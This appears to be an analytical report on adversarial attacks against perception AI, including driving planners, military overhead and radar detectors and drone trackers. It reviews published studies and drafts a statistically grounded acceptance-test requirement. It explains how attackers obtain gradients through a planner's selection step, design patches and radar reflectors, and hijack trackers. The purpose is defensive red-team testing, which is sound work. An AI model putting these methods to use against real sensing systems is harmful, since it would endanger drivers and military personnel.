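An end-to-end network makes the attacker's calculation easier. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that work in roughly the same way. A network turns camera images into an overhead map of features, scores each path in a fixed set of candidates, and selects the highest-scoring one. Every step except the selection has a usable gradient.

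Bouzidi and colleagues replaced the selection with a weighted average of all the candidates:

τ̂ = Σᵥ wᵥτᵥ, where wᵥ = e^(βℓᵥ) / Σᵤ e^(βℓᵤ)

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and β controls how strongly the average is weighted towards the top-scoring path. Suppose the safe path scores 2.0 and a dangerous one 1.8. The real planner selects the safe path, and a tiny change in the image does not alter that choice. With β = 1, the average gives the two paths weights of 55% and 45%, and even a tiny change in either score shifts it. The attacker uses the gradient of this average to alter the image until the dangerous path scores higher than the safe one in the real planner.

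The attack pushed the average path forwards, sideways or into sudden braking. It changed each pixel value in the front camera's image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues ran an attack designed only to distort the image features. The table shows how often the planned path led to an at-fault collision.

| Planner | No attack | Attack on the features | Attack on the path |
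|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

A tester who attacked only the features would have concluded that DiffusionDrive was safe. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score each candidate for collision risk, but those scores come from the same network, so the attacker's gradient passes through them too.

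The attack was white-box, and the benchmark judged each planned path against recorded traffic that did not react, so the test was not closed-loop. A single patch pasted digitally onto other vehicles had much less effect than the pixel changes. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The paper also reports a 100% attack success rate on every planner, but this means little because in one test a patch of random texture also reached 100% on GTRS-Aug without changing its collision rate.

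Modular systems did not depend on missing gradients for their safety either, since Jia and colleagues hijacked a tracker by working backwards from the bounding box they wanted. The end-to-end planners lacked an independent check after the network. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a filter that examines the chosen path before the car follows it. This filter would need information that the attacker has not corrupted, such as lidar distances when the attack is on the camera.

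## RAND's assessment of attacks that hide military objects

Most of the evidence so far comes from cars. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined US military systems instead. Their study, which RAND carried out for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, reached three conclusions:

- Attacks that hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies.
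- Such attacks require a lot of knowledge, and ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.
- Combining sensors, signal-sampling rates and image resolutions lowers the risk further.

In the study's scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. Software analyses each source, a fusion system combines the results, and a person reviews every detection. The enemy can change only the physical scene or its own transmissions. Zhang and colleagues excluded attacks on data inside US networks because an intruder there could do worse damage. They tested the software for each source separately but never built the fusion system, so they measured only individual components.

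### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues ran a one-step gradient attack on a small classifier that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes. The classifier was 73% accurate without an attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
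| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker brought accuracy close to the 10% that guessing would achieve, so these results don't support the claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest the photographs were so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. Military training data would probably be harder to imitate, and a leaked model would then help the attacker more than it did here.

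RAND also tested keeping spare models to replace one that leaks. Splitting the training data among three models lowered each one's accuracy under the black-box attack to 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

Captured equipment would give an enemy the real camera and processing as well as the model, which determined whether attacks succeeded in the camera-processor experiments. If the system uses commercial parts, an enemy may not need to capture anything. Xie and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracking model.

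### A Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep in the California desert from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). Patches 1.2 metres square lay on its roof and along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, and the patches reduced detection to nearly zero in digital images. Zhang and colleagues report that in the field the patches could make a detector split the Jeep into two objects, but stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres).

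Five of the same researchers described the test more harshly in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They could not find one frame in which the patches worked as intended.

However, these patches were a poor test of hiding. They worked by creating false detections inside the patch and drawing the detector away from other objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that someone trying to hide the Jeep would not put such a patch on it, because the false detections would reveal its position. They used the Jeep so that they could film the patch against many backgrounds.

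The patches were also the wrong size. In one set of training images, taken by satellite, each pixel covered 0.3 metres of ground. A patch 160 pixels across therefore represented a square 48 metres wide, 40 times the width of the printed version. Only one patch was prepared for changes in size, and only between half and double. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. An attacker preparing for a particular camera would have optimised the patch for the size at which that camera records it, as was done in the redesigned stop-sign attacks.

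A different kind of patch did better in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, which reports that printed patches on or near cars significantly reduced an overhead detector's performance. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to this earlier work, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. With a roof patch 1.2 by 0.8 metres, filmed from about 40 metres up, the detector's score fell to 20–34% of its value without a patch. At about 60 metres it fell to 21–75%. This patch was smaller than RAND's and worked from higher up, though differences between the cameras may explain part of the gap.

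Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft. But a patch's size in the image depends on the lens and resolution as well as the distance. If a camera can resolve a vehicle well enough to identify it, a roof patch covers the same share of the vehicle at any range. Lack of detail is a harder limit, because at 0.3 metres per pixel a 1.2-metre patch covers only four pixels by four, which leaves little room for a pattern.

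RAND also calculated that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector would still find it every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. This assumes 30 frames a second and independent errors. If the misses cluster, the vehicle could stay hidden much longer. Even with independent errors, a tracker that needs six detections in a row would take about a thousand years on average to create a track. A tracker could accept isolated detections instead, but a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second would move about 50 metres between them, and the tracker would also accept more false detections.

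### Radar reflectors and distorted speech

Metal corner reflectors show up as bright spots in radar images. Zhang and colleagues simulated a 30-centimetre-wide reflector at the centre of each vehicle, which cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images brought its precision back up to 56%. Zhang and colleagues judged reflectors a poor way to hide something, partly because bright spots attract attention.

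The retraining result assumes that the enemy keeps putting the reflector in the same place. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes an attack that positions simulated reflectors so that they work from many viewing angles. Four reflectors fooled a standalone classifier 69.1% of the time. That attack was white-box, and the classifier was not retrained, so neither experiment shows who would win if both sides kept adapting.

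For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues compared an optimised attack with ordinary distortion. Their software's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 82% to 70% under the optimised attack, to 56% with added static and to 32% with a reduced sampling rate. But they had optimised the attack against software that transcribes speech rather than identifying speakers, so the comparison favours ordinary distortion. They cite but did not test FAKEBOB, an attack designed for speaker recognition that succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air in laboratory conditions.

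This was the study's only measured comparison between an adversarial attack and a simpler method. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their patches with camouflage or decoys. Their conclusion that ordinary concealment is often easier is still plausible, since parking under a roof requires no knowledge of a neural network. It is less convincing for a vehicle that has to move in the open.

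### Combining sensors without testing the combination

Of RAND's conclusions, the one about combining sensors depends most on the assumption that the attacker doesn't adapt to the whole system. Zhang and colleagues argued that attacks were limited to one type of sensor, so a printed patch would not fool radar. They didn't run a fusion experiment, but analysed the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her tracking history each time. They concluded that a fusion system should keep an object's history even when its label changes. That is sound design advice, but the crash involved no attacker and is an example of several sensors failing together.

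Cao and colleagues had already hidden one object from both camera and lidar in 2021. Newer attacks target visible and infrared cameras together. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses differences in how printed colours appear in infrared to disrupt both images with one patch. *MEC-Patch* (2026) also states, as RAND does, that cross-checking can expose single-sensor attacks, but it proposes an attack on both sensors based on how materials emit heat. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) targets the alignment between the two images.

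RAND's combination of camera, radar and intercepted radio messages would be harder to defeat with a patch, which cannot change an intercepted message. But the enemy can stop transmitting. The fusion system then has only the camera and radar, and if it requires agreement between sources, the lack of radio messages could help hide the asset.

Zhang and colleagues also suggested running separate models at several image resolutions, but did not test the idea. The stop-sign experiments give it some support, because patterns optimised for one range of sizes worked poorly at others. A proper test would let the attacker optimise against all the resolutions at once.

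### False targets and disguises

Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work because of limited time, limited resources and their sponsor's preference. Their conclusion that the risk is low therefore covers only hidden objects. False objects could matter just as much in their scenario, because a person has to review each detection and an enemy could overwhelm the reviewers. A false object may also need to fool the system only once, as with the production cars that kept detected signs in memory.

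The RAND patches gave some evidence of this risk. When Hartnett and colleagues photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector found many objects that were not there, but the patches did not have this effect when photographed from the drone. Zhang and colleagues point out that false detections also give the defender examples for retraining, which an undetected object does not.

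An enemy can also disguise an object as something harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies hull patches that either hide an uncrewed boat or change its label. The defence checks whether the label fits the boat's movement, so a boat disguised as another type would also have to move like that type. The test does not attribute a missed detection to the patch if bad weather had already hidden the boat.

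### Other views of the threat

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on Air Force testing, partly agrees with RAND. Its committee found that existing research covers attacks that require unimpeded access to the model, and that normal security would probably make such attacks impractical. It considered cyber intrusion the most likely route to the AI components.

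But the committee also said that an enemy can get around this barrier by developing an attack on an accessible model and transferring it, or by manipulating the environment without access to any part of the system. The National Academies therefore recommended research in which red teams, testers who act as the enemy, use camouflage and concealment without breaching security. In RAND's own classifier experiment, an attacker without the model did almost as much damage as one who had it, which supports the committee's concern. The committee also warned that defences built for known attacks do not stop new ones, which weakens RAND's case for retraining after each attack.

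Alhajjar (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the military industry has underestimated the threat of adversarial attacks. Military opponents have the time and ability to develop attacks, and armed forces most want to use robots in places where the enemy controls the surroundings. This is good reason to expect attempts, but Alhajjar's examples are mostly civilian and include no success rates for military systems.

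### Newer tests on military-type sensors

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) supports RAND's finding that height weakens patches. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, a roof decal fooled a pixel-labelling network 69% of the time at 19–30 metres, but 4% of the time at 50–63 metres. Decals fooled object detectors in 3–7% of cases at all heights and angles combined. Unoptimised markings of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of that rate.

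The optimisation method also affected the results. One network appeared almost immune until Shrestha and colleagues changed the attack's objective and how it represented colours. The attack's success rate then rose from 0.5% to 5.9%.

RAND researchers also photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. None of 21 attempts within the simulated height range fooled the detector. If the true success rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 straight failures, so a rate of about 13% can't be ruled out. The decals had rarely fooled detectors in simulation either, so this result gives little evidence about whether printing weakened them.

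Other work covers more sensors but rarely a complete system. *VFACamou* (2026) designs clothing to hide people from drone reconnaissance. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images digitally. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) models its attack on electronic jamming but describes physical use only as a possibility.

| Work | Sensor | What the attacker changes | Target |
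|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Drone camera | Printed patches on and near a Jeep | Standalone detectors |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Overhead camera | Simulated and printed roof decals | Standalone networks |
| *VFACamou* | Drone camera | Clothing | Standalone detectors |
| *SAIPAS* | Imaging radar | Simulated reflectors | Standalone classifier |
| *SRAW-Attack* | Imaging radar | Digital image | Standalone classifiers |
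| *CDUPatch* | Visible and infrared cameras | Printed patch | Standalone two-sensor detectors |
| *When appearance and motion disagree* | Camera | Patch on a boat's hull | Detectors plus a motion check |
| Xie and colleagues | Drone camera | Printed umbrella | Complete civilian drones |

The umbrella attack is the only one in the table that affected the physical behaviour of a complete system, and it was designed for drones following a person within 20 metres. No published test appears to cover an adversarial attack on a fielded military system from its sensors to the operator's decision. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but the published evidence is not enough to establish whether the risk to those systems is low.

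## What a military acceptance test should cover

US acquisition rules already specify part of what to test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which takes place in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how systems survive attack and how well weapons work. It lists what tests of the integrated system "must include" and what tests of the standalone model "may include". A programme can therefore comply with the manual and still skip the standalone model tests, which best explain why an attack failed.

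### Requirements and advice

The manual binds the whole department, although the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programmes on that office's oversight list. Test plans must cover both the AI models and the system that contains them, but planners decide whether to attack the model separately.

The manual requires live-fire tests to include evasion, which it defines broadly as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system. It does not specify how much the attacker knows, require adaptive attacks, or set the number of failed attacks needed to pass. A tester could apparently comply by printing a published adversarial pattern, flying it past the camera three times and recording no effect.

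The manual is stronger on access. Testers work with the programme manager to obtain the model's architecture and trained parameters, software emulations, and interface control documents, which describe the data that pass between parts of the system. They could use these to run most of the attacks in the earlier cases. Programme managers must also set criteria for when to retest the system after it enters service. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it would cover the detector in the drone-warning system but not a language model that summarised alerts for the operator.

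Weapons with autonomous functions must also comply with Directive 3000.09, which, as quoted by the National Academies, requires tests in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The directive probably does not apply to a system that only issues warnings.

The US Congress added statutory duties in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt an AI security policy with standards for testing. It names threats such as tampered models, stolen models and malicious prompts, but not objects altered to fool a sensor, such as a painted drone. The list is open-ended, but the department could satisfy the section's wording without testing against such objects. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and an assessment of every major AI system by January 2028.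 A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a warning system with a few crews at several bases might not qualify.

Of the remaining guidance, which is only advisory, the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit comes closest to calling for tests at several levels. Its checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, asks whether testers have covered every part of the stack, including the sensor, data, model and environment. It includes questions about unit tests of each component in isolation, integration tests of how the components interact, and adversarial attacks on both the components and the system, but it gives no pass mark.

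The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development, warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change a model's output. It recommends involving testers from the start. It treats AI that consists only of hand-written rules as ordinary software, with no special difficulty in moving from component to system. Applying that advice to the hand-written parts of a mixed pipeline would be risky, because the hijacked trackers were ordinary software working as designed, and attackers exploited them by controlling what the neural network passed to them.

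Britain's Ministry of Defence also separates requirements from guidance. The first part of its 2024 publication on dependable AI is a directive that its staff must follow, and guidance goes in a separate part.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute (Department of War, 2026). The test manual is an internal rule, so the board could apparently waive any part of it that the law does not require.

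The strategy also calls for giving users the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. Many of these are generative models, which the manual excludes, so the fastest-changing systems have the least developed test rules. Kane and Chaudhry argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon removed barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it fields. They point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it.

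The independent test office has shrunk. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, records 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

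Outsiders can also see less of the Pentagon's testing and AI oversight. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the test office had removed all its public reports from its website. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The division's parent office, now the Super Intelligence Office according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), no longer lists most of its leaders publicly.

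The test rules may change soon. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no replacement for the AI guidebook by April 2026. But the log is incomplete, since it omits the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February. GAO has recommended that the department revise its test policies to include repeated rounds of testing and digital twins, which are detailed software copies of a system. A buyer who wants adversarial tests should therefore write them into the contract instead of relying on a central office to ask for them.

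### A red team still under construction

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks and tools for testing those defences under its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). It wants a newer programme, SABER, to produce a framework for using red teams in operational tests of ground and air systems.

DARPA acknowledges that researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulation or in physical conditions far cleaner than those on a battlefield, and calls the operational risks "largely unknown". This fits the lack of published tests on fielded systems and is a reason not to treat RAND's low estimate of the risk as settled.

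According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the teams that develop attacks will get details of the ground vehicles and drones at the start and again as the exercises take shape. They could then adapt their attacks to a particular target, which nobody did for the four production cars. But SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that no well-developed capability exists for assessing fielded AI systems in this way, so a buyer writing a requirement now can't assume that a trained red team is available.

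### Model, system or both

Testing only the model takes little effort. Testers can run thousands of images overnight, compute full gradients and see which inputs cause errors. Gradients accounted for most of the improvement in hiding the altered traffic cone.

The model's score is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a system. The published stop-sign attacks often fooled the detectors but never made the simulated car run the sign. The umbrella pattern did poorly on unfamiliar trackers but crashed two commercial drones in most flights. A buyer who relied on the model's score could have rejected an adequate car and accepted a vulnerable drone. The National Academies say more generally that how engineers integrate an AI component can widen or narrow the attack surface.

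Testing only the integrated system measures what the buyer cares about, but leaves several possible explanations when an attack fails. With the four production cars, outsiders couldn't tell whether memory or poor transfer had defeated the altered signs. The explanation also matters after acceptance. Suppose a drone-warning system passes because its tracker keeps a lost object for two seconds, and the supplier later shortens this to half a second to reduce phantom tracks. Unless someone knew that the system had passed because of the longer setting, nobody would realize that the test result no longer applied.

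Testing both the isolated classifier and the complete system in stages costs more, but each stage can supply the next with better attacks. Testers first attack the model with full access to its gradients, then carry those attacks through the real software, using substitutes or search where there is no gradient. They adjust the attacks that still work to the real camera and processor, and use only the strongest in live flight tests. Skipping that adjustment could waste the live tests, since almost none of Phan and colleagues' patterns worked through the camera until they included the camera in the optimisation.

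Acceptance should depend only on the system's final behaviour. If the model fails but the system still behaves correctly, testers should find the step that stopped the error and attack it. If they can't find that step, they should suspect masked gradients and check for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

Testing the model separately before integration finds faults while they are still cheap to fix. This test should also look for tampering in the supply chain, which the National Academies consider the main adversarial risk at the model level. An enemy may have planted a hidden trigger in open-source code or training data, and a few dozen flights are very unlikely to set it off. Beyond these benefits, a separate model test may add little if a good red team with full access attacks the model during the system test and keeps records.

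### How much a failed attack proves

Let p be the true chance that an attack succeeds in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the attack's probability of success, p, were above the upper bound, a test would produce this few successes less than one time in 20. When no attack succeeds in n runs, the bound is about 63% for 3 runs, 26% for 10 and 5% for 59. For larger n, it is close to 3/n.

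The table also shows how often a system would pass each test. Where a test allows some successful attacks, the bound applies to a system that has the maximum number allowed.

| Runs | Attack successes allowed | Upper bound after a pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% | 97% | 51% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 90% | 11% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% | under 0.1% |
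| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% | 5% | under 0.1% |

If an attack defeats a system one time in five, a three-run test will still pass that system about half the time. The 59-run test protects the buyer but is hard on the supplier, because a system that the attack defeats only 1% of the time still fails the test 45% of the time. Allowing up to two successful attacks in 124 runs gives the buyer the same bound and the supplier a much better chance of passing. Both sides have to agree on the number of runs and allowed successes beforehand, because the bound no longer holds if they keep adding runs after a bad result until the rate looks acceptable.

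Independent test flights are difficult to achieve outdoors. If the same painted drone flies 60 times over six days, flights on the same day share the light and the weather. A common correction divides the number of flights by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flights per day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. With ten flights a day and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 flights count as about 16 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5% to about 17%. If the day's weather entirely determined the result, they would count as six.

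Some misses will have nothing to do with the attack. A system that misses an unpainted drone one time in ten has a 0.2% chance of completing 59 flights without a miss, even if the paint has no effect. Those misses are a good reason to reject the system, but they are not evidence about the attack. Testers need control flights with unpainted drones to measure the attack's effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 20%, they need about 160 flights with the attack and 160 without.

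Testers can also overestimate an attack if they select it and measure its success rate using the same runs. Suppose they try 20 useless patterns against this system, with five flights each. There is an 82% chance that at least one pattern will coincide with two or more misses, and so appear to work at least 40% of the time. Testers should choose the strongest attack in one set of runs and measure it in a fresh set.

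A few live runs can be very useful for checking a simulation if the attack is strong. If the simulation predicts that an attack will succeed half the time and it fails in all ten live runs, something is wrong with the simulation, because chance would produce that result only about one time in a thousand. If it predicts a 5% success rate, ten failures are the most likely outcome and show almost nothing about whether the simulation is accurate. The live runs should therefore include at least one attack that is expected to work.

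These bounds apply only to the attacks that were tested. After a printed pattern has failed 299 times, the chance that a different pattern works is as uncertain as before.

### Cost, safety, secrecy and updates

Running 59 live flights for each of four attacks in each of three lighting conditions would take 708 flights, or 177 hours at 15 minutes each. The expense is a good argument against testing everything live, but a much weaker one against the earlier stages, which reduce the number of attacks that need live flights. The manual already tells testers to automate as much as possible and to use relevant data from the supplier's own tests.

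Safety limits testing more when a system steers a vehicle or fires a weapon, because a successful attack could hurt someone. The manual allows testers to combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures safely. For example, testers can disconnect the weapon and record where it would have aimed. A warning system is easier to test safely, since the worst result of a test flight is a missing alarm, but the base should not depend on the test unit for protection while the red team is trying to blind it.

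Suppliers may refuse to disclose their interfaces, or the interfaces may be classified. As part of the Pentagon's push for speed, the Department of War ordered programme managers to require modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to integrate a part without the main contractor. That documentation should also let a cleared tester feed false boxes to the tracker. An allied country buying a finished American system may get much less documentation. It can still query a purchased unit and train a proxy on the unit's output, but it should label the result a black-box test and expect a determined enemy to do better.

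The hardest objection is that detectors are updated often. No one can fly 93 approaches every month, and a buyer who insists on it may keep an old detector that misses new drones. Rerunning saved attacks on each new version can badly overstate the improvement. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Google's file-type network, most existing attacks stopped working, although the new network was not inherently harder to attack. Testers also need to rerun the optimisation that produced the attacks, which takes computing time but no flying once the software exists.

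### A sample requirement

The following clauses are an illustration for the drone-warning system, with invented numbers. They don't come from a real contract.

1. The system fails an approach if the operator has no warning that identifies a drone by the time it is 300 metres away. It fails a 24-hour watch if an attack causes more than two false warnings.
2. The attacker may paint or reshape the drone as long as it still flies, choose its route and time of day, and use decoys. The attacker may not enter the system's computers, which separate cyber tests cover.
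3. One red team receives the network's weights, all source code and settings, and a working unit. A second team receives only a working unit. The teams report their results separately.
4. Each team has eight weeks and is independent of the supplier. The team with full access optimises for the failures in clause 1 through the whole chain, from the drone's appearance to the alert. For every step without a usable gradient, it records whether it used a substitute, a proxy model, a target worked out backwards from a later stage, or search.
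5. That team tries at least one attack aimed at each of the detector, the tracker, the fusion step and the alert rule, and one meant to delay the warning. It also shows that its method succeeds when it removes all limits on the drone's appearance.
6. The supplier provides a way to record and replace the data between every two parts. Testers feed the tracker false, missing and late detections, feed the fusion step false tracks, and report the smallest disturbance that causes a failure.
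7. Each team's strongest attack may cause at most two failures in 124 simulated approaches, which must differ in route, weather and background and must not have served to develop the attack.
8. The strongest attack overall then flies 93 live approaches over at least 15 days, mixed at random with 30 flights by an unpainted drone. The operators don't know which is which. At most one attacked approach may fail.

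The 300 metres in clause 1 is the near edge of the drone system's critical range, so a supplier can't pass by showing that the detector works at close range. Any late warning counts as a failure, whatever its cause, because the base is equally unprotected. The unpainted flights help to show whether the paint caused the delay.

The demonstration without limits in clause 5 checks the test itself. If an attack fails even without limits, its other failures are little evidence that the system is robust. The National Academies suggest a similar check for software that monitors an AI model in service, in which testers make the model fail on purpose and see whether the software detects the failure.

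Clause 6 measures how much control over the detector an attacker needs to make the system fail. If two false boxes are enough to lose a drone, as they nearly were for the hijacked trackers, the system depends heavily on its detector, and the buyer should worry about any attack that briefly controls it. If failure takes five seconds of continuous control, a weak detector matters less.

The live flights would take about 31 flying hours. Even if the results were fully independent, a pass would only show that the true rate for that one attack is below about 5%. The eight-week limit also favors the defender, because an enemy may have years. The buyer could partly make up for this by paying the red team a bonus for every attack that works.

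The last clause sets out when to test again.

| What changed | What testers repeat |
|---|---|
| Network weights | The optimisation, then the simulated approaches; live flights only if failures increase |
| Camera, lens, image processor or resizing | New recordings and proxy models, the optimisation, and a short set of live flights |
| Tracker, fusion, alert rule or any threshold | The interface tests and the attacks aimed at that part |
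| Radar hardware or settings | The fusion tests, the simulated approaches and a short set of live flights |
| An enemy may have captured a unit | Nothing, if the full-access tests are current; otherwise all of clauses 4 to 7 |
| An unexplained miss in service | A replay of the recorded data through each part, then the tests for whichever part failed |

Ten updates that each seem too minor to require new live flights may together leave a system quite unlike the one that passed. The contract should therefore also require live flights at a fixed interval, perhaps once a year, however minor the updates seem.
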